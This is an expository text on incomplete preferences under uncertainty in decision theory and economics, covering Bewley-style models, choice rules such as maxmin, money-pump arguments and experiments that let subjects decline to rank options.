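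Bewley assumes incomplete preferences and inertia, whereas Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, starts with axioms about how the status quo affects choice and derives a set of priors. The person leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior in the set. In one version of the theory, the person uses a single prior from inside the set to choose among options that beat the status quo, and to choose when there is no status quo. The axioms give inertia a behavioural foundation, but Ortoleva still takes the status quo as given.

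### Why people may not trade

Two people with complete preferences, the same utility function and the same prior can often gain by insuring each other. Suppose two farmers have logarithmic utility and both believe that E has probability 0.5. The first earns 110 if E happens and 90 otherwise, and the second earns 90 if E happens and 110 otherwise. If the first pays the second 10 when E happens and receives 10 otherwise, both have 100 for certain.

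Now suppose that each farmer's set of priors contains every value of p from 0.4 to 0.6, and that each treats their own income as the status quo. For each small unit of income that the first farmer gives up if E happens, they want at least 1.23 units if it does not, because the exchange must be worthwhile even when p is 0.6. The second farmer will offer at most 0.81 units in return, because the exchange must be worthwhile to them even when p is 0.4, so the two do not trade. With these priors, they trade only when the higher income is more than 1.5 times the lower one.

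Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, study such preferences in a general equilibrium model, where all markets clear together. They find that uncertainty makes equilibrium prices and allocations indeterminate, whatever people own initially, and they give conditions under which some assets do not trade at all. In the farmers' case, neither farmer wants to trade at any price between about 0.81 and 1.23, so every price in that range is an equilibrium. Equilibria still change continuously as uncertainty increases, so a little uncertainty changes the standard model's predictions only slightly. On its own, a lack of trade is weak evidence for Bewley's theory, since transaction costs could also prevent small exchanges.

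Chambers and Melkonyan show that the absence of trade depends on incomes being fixed. If farmers can choose how to prepare for drought, many plans may be undominated, and two identical farmers may choose different ones. For example, one might build irrigation while the other does not. The two farmers would then have to give up different amounts of wet-year income to secure a little more income in a drought, so both could potentially gain from trade.

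### Doubt about tastes and beliefs together

Completeness for constant acts rules out incomplete preferences that come from tastes. Gilboa and colleagues admit that this is restrictive. A person who cannot choose between a small rental car and a comfortable one may simply be unsure how much they will drive, which is uncertainty about the state of the world. But someone in a familiar restaurant who cannot choose between steak and lobster may face no relevant uncertainty. A modeller could invent states in which each dish gives a different amount of pleasure, but this would be artificial.

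Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. Bewley's model represents the first with many priors and one utility function, and they represent the second with one prior and many utility functions. Someone indecisive only in beliefs can rank all constant acts. Someone indecisive only in tastes may not be able to, but can rank any two bets with the same two prizes if they can rank the prizes. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella give axioms for the model of tastes and show that, under independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness characterizes the two models jointly.

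Doubt about probabilities and doubt about the value of prizes can occur together, as when members of a household disagree about both. The natural representation is then a set of pairs (p, u), each a prior and a utility function, with f ≽ g when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every pair.

Suppose Ann assigns probability 0.4 to E and utility 0.4 to cocoa, while Ben assigns 0.6 to each. Both assign utility 1 to tea and 0 to coffee. The first act gives cocoa if E happens, and otherwise a lottery with a 0.49 chance of tea and a 0.51 chance of coffee. The second act gives a lottery with a 0.51 chance of tea and a 0.49 chance of coffee if E happens, and cocoa otherwise.

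| Pair | Probability of E | Utility of cocoa | First act | Second act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.454 | 0.444 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.556 | 0.546 |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Ann's prior, Ben's utility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.534 | 0.564 |

Ann and Ben both prefer the first act. Ann thinks cocoa is worse than either lottery, so she would rather receive it if E occurs, which she considers less likely than not. Ben thinks cocoa is better than either lottery, so he would also rather receive it if E occurs, which he considers more likely than not. But a person whose prior and utility are halfway between theirs prefers the second act, and so does a person with Ann's prior and Ben's utility.

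In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane report a general theorem they proved in 1989. Suppose that two people have different priors and different utility functions, but rank at least two prizes in the same order. Then the only pairs of a prior and a utility function that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own two. The set of such pairs is therefore disconnected, and the separating hyperplane argument does not apply to it directly. Seidenfeld and colleagues instead use transfinite induction to extend incomplete preferences step by step. They obtain a set of pairs with almost state-independent utilities, meaning that with high probability the value of a lottery varies only slightly from state to state.

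In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) gives a simpler method for finitely many states and prizes. It starts with functions v(s, c) that give a value to each prize c in each state s. A prior–utility pair is the special case in which v(s, c) = p(s)u(c). The general functions form a convex set, so the hyperplane argument works for them. In the example, the average of Ann's and Ben's functions respects every preference they share, but it is not a prior–utility pair because it implies that cocoa has utility 0.52 if E happens and 0.48 otherwise.

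Anscombe and Aumann exclude such differences between states with a state-independence axiom. Under this axiom, a person who ranks two lotteries one way when a particular event happens must rank them the same way when any other event happens, provided the first event has some minimum positive probability. Nau shows that when preferences are incomplete, the axiom guarantees only that at least one function in the set is a prior–utility pair. It places no restriction on lotteries the person cannot rank.

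For example, suppose a third person, Cara, joins Ann and Ben. Cara gives E probability 0.5 and cocoa utility 0.55 if E happens and 0.45 otherwise. Both utilities lie between Ann's and Ben's, so in each state the household still ranks cocoa against a lottery between tea and coffee only when the chance of tea is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. The household's preferences satisfy the state-independence axiom, but no set of prior–utility pairs can represent them, because Cara's function doesn't come from a single prior–utility pair and isn't a mixture of Ann's and Ben's functions. Nau gives a stronger axiom that excludes such cases.

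Even then, the priors may not be the person's true beliefs. Nau points out that the scale of a person's utility might differ between states without violating any axiom. Someone who cares twice as much about prizes when it rains would make the same choices as someone who cares about them equally in all weather but thinks rain more likely.

Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) give axioms for strict preference in two models with many utility functions, one with many priors and the other with a single prior. Riella (2015), in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty with indecisiveness in tastes*, does the same for preorders.

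### Stakes, transitivity and independence

In all these models, multiplying a bet's stakes, measured in utility, does not change whether the bet is better than doing nothing. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, questions this. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and nine of fifteen draws, each with replacement, have been black. A bet wins 15 dollars if the next ball is black and loses 10 if it is white, so it breaks even when 40 percent of the balls are black. If the true proportion were 40 percent, nine or more black draws would have a probability of about 9.5 percent. A statistical test would therefore reject that proportion at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent one. Hill thinks a person may reasonably prefer this bet to doing nothing, yet have no preference when the possible win is 1.5 million dollars and the possible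 loss is 1 million.

Hill assumes that utility is linear in money, so ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the difference. Under this assumption, the small bet is equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of the large one, so independence requires the same answer for both. Hill keeps independence and transitivity only for options that the person can rank, so they may prefer each small increase in the stakes without preferring the large bet to nothing.

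Variational Bewley preferences, which Faro introduced in 2015, also make stakes matter. Each prior p has a number c(p), which is lower for more plausible priors and 0 for the most plausible. As Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, defines them, f ≽ g holds when

Σ p(s)u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every prior p.

An implausible prior p can therefore prevent a ranking only if it favours g by more than c(p). If c takes only the values 0 and infinity, these are ordinary Bewley preferences.

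In the betting example, let c(p) be 10 times the distance of p from 0.5 when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, and infinite otherwise. A bet that wins or loses 5 dollars is then at least as good as doing nothing, because its worst expected value, −1 at p = 0.4, is no lower than −c(0.4). The 10-dollar bet is at least as good as the 5-dollar bet for the same reason, since the difference between them is another 5-dollar bet. But the 10-dollar bet is not at least as good as doing nothing, because its expected value at p = 0.4 is −2, which is below −c(0.4), so transitivity fails. Independence also fails, because an equal mixture of the 10-dollar bet and doing nothing is equivalent to the 5-dollar bet. Nakamura notes that variational Bewley preferences satisfy either transitivity or independence only if they are ordinary Bewley preferences.

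*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) relaxes completeness and transitivity together. It builds on Lehrer and Teper's justifiable preferences (2011), in which f ≽ g requires only that at least one prior give f at least as high an expected utility as g. These preferences are complete but may not be transitive. For example, with priors from 0.4 to 0.6, the 10-dollar bet is exactly as good as 1 dollar and exactly as good as getting nothing, although 1 dollar is better than nothing.

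Nakamura and Yanagita use a collection of sets of priors, and f ≽ g when, for at least one set, f has at least as much expected utility as g under every prior in the set. This gives Bewley preferences if there is only one set, and justifiable preferences if each set contains only one prior. They also consider a second test, in which every set must contain at least one prior under which f has at least as much expected utility as g. If the preferences are complete, then for some collection f ≽ g holds exactly when f passes at least one of the two tests. A weak form of transitivity leads to a rule that requires f to pass both. It requires only that if a constant act x is at least as good as an act f, and f is at least as good as a constant act y, then x is at least as good as y.

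Combining the views of people who disagree about probabilities remains difficult even when preferences can be incomplete. Nakamura reports that Danan and co-authors showed in 2016 that a planner who respects every unanimous preference can use only priors shared by everyone whose utility receives positive weight. The result holds if the planner and all individuals have Bewley preferences and individuals' tastes are sufficiently diverse. If Ann's priors for E run from 0.3 to 0.5 and Ben's from 0.4 to 0.6, a planner who gives weight to both can use only priors from 0.4 to 0.5.

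Nakamura proves that the requirement is stricter for variational Bewley preferences, because the individuals must share a most plausible prior. If Ann considers 0.49 most plausible and Ben 0.51, the planner must ignore one of them, even if each considers the other's prior almost as plausible as their own.

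## Choosing between unranked options and testing whether people have them

Neither a set of utility functions nor a set of priors determines what people choose when they cannot rank their options. Evren gives the example of Klaus, an academic who must book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether the guest prefers vegetarian food or meat. One restaurant specializes in vegetarian dishes, another is a steakhouse, and a third serves both kinds of food at a lower quality. Suppose the utilities are these:

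| Restaurant | Guest prefers vegetarian food | Guest prefers meat |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 1 | 0 |
| Steakhouse | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Klaus has no idea what the guest likes, so his priors include every probability from 0 to 1, and he cannot rank any two of the restaurants. The same numbers could describe someone with two utility functions, one in each column.

### Rules for choosing

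The most permissive rule lets Klaus choose any undominated option, meaning that he strictly prefers no other available option to it. All three restaurants are undominated.

He could instead settle on one prior and maximize expected utility. If he gives probability w to the guest preferring vegetarian food, the vegetarian restaurant has expected utility w, the steakhouse 1 − w and the mixed restaurant 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the mixed restaurant is never best. With two utility functions, the same calculation shows that no weighted average of them makes the mixed restaurant best.

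Economists often look for undominated options by maximizing one weighted average after another, which is called scalarization. This method doesn't find the mixed restaurant because the menu contains no lotteries over restaurants. If Klaus can toss a fair coin between the vegetarian restaurant and the steakhouse, his expected utility is 0.5 whatever the guest likes, so he prefers the coin toss to the mixed restaurant. Yuval Heller proposed in 2012 that people should choose only options that remain undominated when all lotteries over the options are also available, which excludes the mixed restaurant.

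Evren proved that scalarization finds exactly the undominated options if the menu contains all mixtures of its members and strict preference satisfies independence and open continuity. Each alternative to an undominated option has a list of how much better or worse it is under each utility function. These lists form a convex set, and none of them has only positive entries. A hyperplane therefore separates them from the all-positive lists, and its coefficients give non-negative weights under which no alternative has a higher weighted sum of utilities.

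Under closed continuity, scalarization can fail in two ways. In the drinks example, the low function gives cocoa the same value as a lottery with a 0.3 chance of tea, so someone who maximizes it may take the lottery although they strictly prefer cocoa. Using only Aumann utilities avoids this mistake but can miss undominated options. Suppose the available pairs of expected utilities (a, b) fill the quarter disc a² + b² ≤ 1, with a and b non-negative. The point (1, 0) is undominated, but it doesn't maximize any average that gives b some weight, because the average is higher a little further along the arc.

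Undominated options can also change abruptly under closed continuity. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) gives an example in which a consumer has 1 dollar and two utility functions, q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts of two goods. The first good costs 1 dollar a unit. If the second costs even slightly more, one unit of the first good is undominated, because every other affordable bundle has a lower q₁ + q₂. When the second good costs exactly 1 dollar, the consumer strictly prefers one unit of it to one unit of the first.

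Maxmin, a more cautious rule, ranks options by their lowest expected utility across the priors in the set. That minimum is 0 for the vegetarian restaurant and the steakhouse and 0.4 for the mixed restaurant, so Klaus books the mixed restaurant, which he could not choose by scalarization.

| Rule | Choice from the three restaurants | Choice if the coin toss is available |
|---|---|---|
| Any undominated option | any of the three | vegetarian, steakhouse or coin toss |
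| Best under some prior | vegetarian or steakhouse | vegetarian, steakhouse or coin toss |
| Maxmin | mixed | coin toss |

Gilboa and colleagues derive maxmin as a way to complete Bewley's ranking. They distinguish an "objective" ranking, which a person could convince others to accept, from a "subjective" one, which others could not convince the person is wrong. The objective ranking may be incomplete, but the subjective ranking must be complete because the person eventually has to decide. Two axioms link them:

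- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if an act g is not objectively at least as good as a constant act x, then x is subjectively at least as good as g.

A single set of priors represents the objective ranking by unanimity and the subjective ranking by maxmin exactly when three conditions hold. First, the objective ranking must satisfy the axioms for Bewley preferences. Second, the subjective ranking must be a complete, monotone and continuous preorder that satisfies independence for mixtures with constant acts. Third, the two rankings must jointly satisfy Consistency and Caution.

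Maxmin does not satisfy full independence. With priors from 0.4 to 0.6, the earlier bet on E that wins 15 dollars or loses 8 has a lowest expected value of 1.20 dollars, and so does a bet against E with the same stakes. An equal mixture of the two is worth 3.50 dollars whether or not E occurs, so someone using maxmin is indifferent between the bets but strictly prefers the mixture. If the subjective ranking satisfied full independence, Consistency would require it to maximize expected utility under one prior from the set.

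Gilboa and colleagues admit that Caution is extreme. Suppose someone knows nothing about the probabilities of the states, and an act is worth 1 in every state except one, where it is worth −0.01. Under Caution, they choose a certain 0 over this act, because one of their priors gives the bad state probability 1. A less cautious person might apply maxmin to only some of the priors.

### The negative dominance objection

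Klaus prefers the coin toss to the mixed restaurant, yet he prefers neither of the restaurants the toss could select to the mixed one. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that rules this out. It allows a person to strictly prefer a lottery f to a lottery g only if they strictly prefer some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g. The axiom is uncontroversial for complete preferences, because it then forbids strictly preferring f only when every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f.

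Lederman's example is a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but cannot rank trades of one for the other. The pair (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges. The consumer cannot rank (4, −2) or (−2, 4) against no change. An even chance of the two trades gives an average gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would prefer to no change. But they will get only one of the trades, and neither is better than no change.

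Lederman shows that the same conflict arises even if the consumer does not value every lottery by averaging both fruits. Independence leads to the conflict when combined with the much weaker assumption that the consumer uses averages only when a lottery changes the amount of one fruit and holds the other fixed.

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is then exactly as good as no change, and the same is true of oranges. By independence, so is a lottery with equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
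2. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By independence, the lottery is now strictly better than no change.
3. The outcomes (0, 4) and (−4, 4) include the same number of oranges, so an even chance of them is exactly as good as (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is exactly as good as (4, −2).
4. An even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2) is therefore strictly better than no change, although neither trade is.

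Lederman prefers to give up independence and constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance. Losing independence is a serious drawback, because every representation by sets of utility functions with expected values requires it. Another solution, which Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied in 2008, is to require that if several options are each unranked against no change, any average of them is too. But a consumer who treats apples and oranges alike cannot satisfy this requirement, because the average of the two trades gives her more of both fruits.

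The remaining reply is to reject Negative Dominance. This is most convincing for groups. Suppose a vegetarian and a meat eater have the utilities in the two columns of the restaurant table. Both would rather toss the coin than go to the mixed restaurant, but Negative Dominance would forbid their household to share that preference. The case is less clear for a single person. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an action if, in every state of the world, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. However the coin lands, the mixed restaurant is no worse than the one the coin selects, so Competitiveness lets Klaus book it even when he could toss the coin.

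Klaus's preferences also allow him to waste money. He could pay a small fee for the coin toss and then exchange the restaurant it selects for the mixed one. Neither step goes against his preferences, but he ends up with the mixed restaurant and has lost the fee.

### Exploitation through a series of swaps

In the usual exploitation argument, which does not need a coin, a person swaps A for an unranked option B and then swaps B for a slightly worse version of A. For example, the cocoa drinker might exchange a lottery with a 0.51 chance of tea for cocoa, and then exchange the cocoa for a lottery with a 0.50 chance. Repeating these swaps could reduce the chance of tea almost to 0.3, below which the drinker would refuse to give up cocoa for the lottery.

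Bales and colleagues describe a cycle with no such limit. The person swaps A for B, pays ten cents to replace B with an improved version, B⁺, swaps B⁺ for A, and starts again. If B⁺ is also unranked against A, and losing money does not change these preferences, the payments can continue indefinitely.

Incomplete preferences permit these swaps but do not require them. Someone with cyclic strict preferences wants to make every swap, whereas the cocoa drinker could refuse the first one without giving up anything they prefer. The argument therefore counts against a rule that allows any undominated option at each step regardless of earlier choices, not against incomplete preferences in general.

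People who follow inertia avoid the loss because, by transitivity, they finish with either their original option or something strictly better. But inertia can also make them miss gains, as with the two bets that together win 2 dollars.

Memory prevents the loss with a smaller drawback than inertia. Bales and colleagues note that people who take their past decisions into account may be able to avoid exploitation, and cite Mandler's 2005 work on such choices. Suppose the drinker never accepts an option that is worse than one they could have kept earlier. They can still exchange the 0.51 lottery for cocoa. If someone later offers a 0.65 lottery for the cocoa, they can accept it, a gain they would have missed under inertia. But they refuse the 0.50 lottery because they remember the 0.51 one. The drawback is that their choices depend on their history. Someone with the same preferences who started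 with cocoa could reasonably accept the 0.50 lottery.

### Why forced choices are not enough

A single forced choice cannot reveal an unranked pair, since people must take something even if they can't rank the options. Several choices together reveal more, but only with further assumptions. Gorno and Rivello consider a consumer who, when two goods cost the same, sometimes buys one unit of the first and sometimes one unit of the second. If this consumer has complete preferences and always wants more of each good, they must be indifferent between the two. If the price of the second good then rises by 50 percent, they should buy only the first. A consumer who cannot rank the goods might instead buy two-thirds of a unit of the second, but someone whose tastes have changed or who has made a mistake might do the same.

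*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) faces the same difficulty. It analyses an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three assets at many different prices. Each asset paid in one of three states, and the subjects knew the probability of only one state. Only 20 subjects, or 13 percent, made choices perfectly consistent with maximizing any utility function, but models with complete preferences came close to fitting the choices of many others. The paper scores each subject by the share of the budget at which all inconsistencies disappear. For expected utility with equal probabilities, 28.6 percent scored above 0.9, compared with 68.2 percent for a broader class that includes models with many priors. The inconsistencies could come from incomplete preferences or from errors, and someone with incomplete preferences who fills every gap by a fixed rule would produce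 none.

### Measuring the gaps

*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) measures how incomplete a person's preferences are by the range of options they cannot rank against a given bet. To measure doubt about beliefs, a bet on an event E is compared with lotteries that offer the same prizes at known probabilities. If the person's priors for E run from 0.4 to 0.6, they cannot rank the bet against lotteries with winning probabilities in that range, and the measure is 0.2. Karni and Vierø prove that this measure does not depend on the prizes or the person's utility functions when every prior in one set is combined with every utility function in another.

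One measure of doubt about tastes is the gap between the highest and lowest values, in sure money, that a lottery has under a person's utility functions. Suppose a person has two utility functions for money, x and √x. An even chance of 100 dollars or nothing is worth 50 dollars under x and 25 under √x, so the measure is 25. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) divided this gap by the difference between the prizes, which gives 0.25. For small risks, the measure is proportional to the largest difference in risk aversion between the person's utility functions.

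A bet on an unknown event E can involve both kinds of doubt. If the bet pays 100 dollars when E happens and nothing otherwise, and the priors again run from 0.4 to 0.6, it is worth 40 to 60 dollars under the utility function x and 16 to 36 dollars under √x. The person cannot rank it against any sum between 16 and 60 dollars, so the overall measure is 44. Karni and Vierø show that, in a simple investment model, people with more incomplete preferences respond less to price changes and are harder to predict.

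### Experiments that allow people not to choose

Danan and Ziegelmeyer let people pay a small fee to postpone a choice between a lottery and a certain sum. Someone who already prefers one option, or is indifferent, has no reason to pay, so paying is evidence against both preference and indifference. But Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) point out in *Difficult Decisions* that the design does not exclude other reasons for paying: people might have unstable preferences, value flexibility or randomization, or expect to learn more.

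In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) had subjects make a series of choices between a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn of unknown composition and a lottery with the same prizes and a known winning probability, which varied across choices. Subjects could also choose a mixture that gave them the bet or the lottery with equal probability. A person who maximizes expected utility is willing to choose the mixture only at the one winning probability that makes the lottery as good as the bet. The same is true under maxmin, because the mixture is worth the average of the two. Choosing the mixture at several winning probabilities therefore contradicts both theories.

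People with other complete preferences may strictly prefer mixing, but they should then be willing to pay something for it. Cettolin and Riedl therefore asked subjects to pay to keep the mixture. About half the subjects chose the mixture several times but sometimes refused to pay for it. Cettolin and Riedl found this behaviour consistent with variational Bewley preferences and ruled out probability weighting, mistakes and intransitive indifference as explanations.

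The most direct way to test whether people have unranked options is to let them say that they don't know. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to compare bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One bet paid 2 dollars if it was and 14 if it was not. In each of 50 comparisons, subjects could rank either bet higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they did not know how to rank them. An algorithm used the rankings to select a bet for payment and ignored every "don't know". Subjects therefore had a reason to rank two bets only when they thought the ranking reflected their preferences.

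Thirty-nine percent of subjects (252) said "don't know" at least once. They did so in only about 7 percent of their comparisons, or about 3 percent of comparisons across all subjects. Subjects had a separate answer for equal bets, which distinguishes "don't know" from indifference. Haste probably doesn't explain the "don't know" answers, because they took the longest. When Nielsen and Rigotti used more complex and ambiguous bets, 76 percent of subjects said "don't know" at least once.

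Subjects also made the same comparisons without the options "equal" and "don't know". They violated transitivity far more often when forced to choose, and Nielsen and Rigotti attribute about a third of these violations to indifference and incomplete preferences. In at least one comparison, 95 percent of subjects strictly preferred one bet when free not to choose and the other when forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as indirect signs of incomplete preferences. The reversals are weaker evidence than the "don't know" answers, since one careless answer in 50 comparisons is enough to produce one. But they were most common in the comparisons where other subjects most often said "don't know", which random errors alone would not explain.

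Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps come mainly from tastes. Among subjects who were certain of the probability of a verb, 36 percent said "don't know" at least once, compared with 43 percent of those who were uncertain. Telling subjects the probability of the event did not change the overall share. Halevy and colleagues criticize the payment method because it does not guarantee that honest answers are best for the subject, and because subjects cannot teach the algorithm that they would rather randomize.

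Their own experiment removes doubt about tastes by offering bets on which of two shapes is larger. Both bets have the same prize, so everyone should want to bet on the larger shape. For each bet, subjects state the winning probability, or a range of probabilities, at which a lottery would be just as good. If the experimenter draws a lottery with a probability inside the range, the subject receives the bet or the lottery with equal chances. Subjects can also randomize between the two bets.

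Expected utility requires a single number for each bet, and the two numbers must add up to 1. Maxmin also requires single numbers, but they can add up to less than 1. A subject who gives a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for each bet and then tosses a fair coin between them violates both theories, as well as much more general models of complete preferences that favour mixing. Many choices fitted expected utility. Those that did not were almost always inconsistent with the common models that have many priors and complete preferences, and often with the more general models too. Halevy and colleagues argue that confusion, unstable preferences and enjoyment of randomization do not explain the results. The results show that doubt about beliefs can produce gaps on its own, but not that it is more common than doubt about tastes.

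Incomplete preferences also appear in choices without risk. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. For most of the people who deferred, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their choices better than utility maximization did. Gerasimou's *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) also let subjects select several options from a menu, which helps distinguish indifference from indecision. The choices of nearly 60 percent of subjects fitted one of three models with stable preferences, which could include indifference, unranked options or both.
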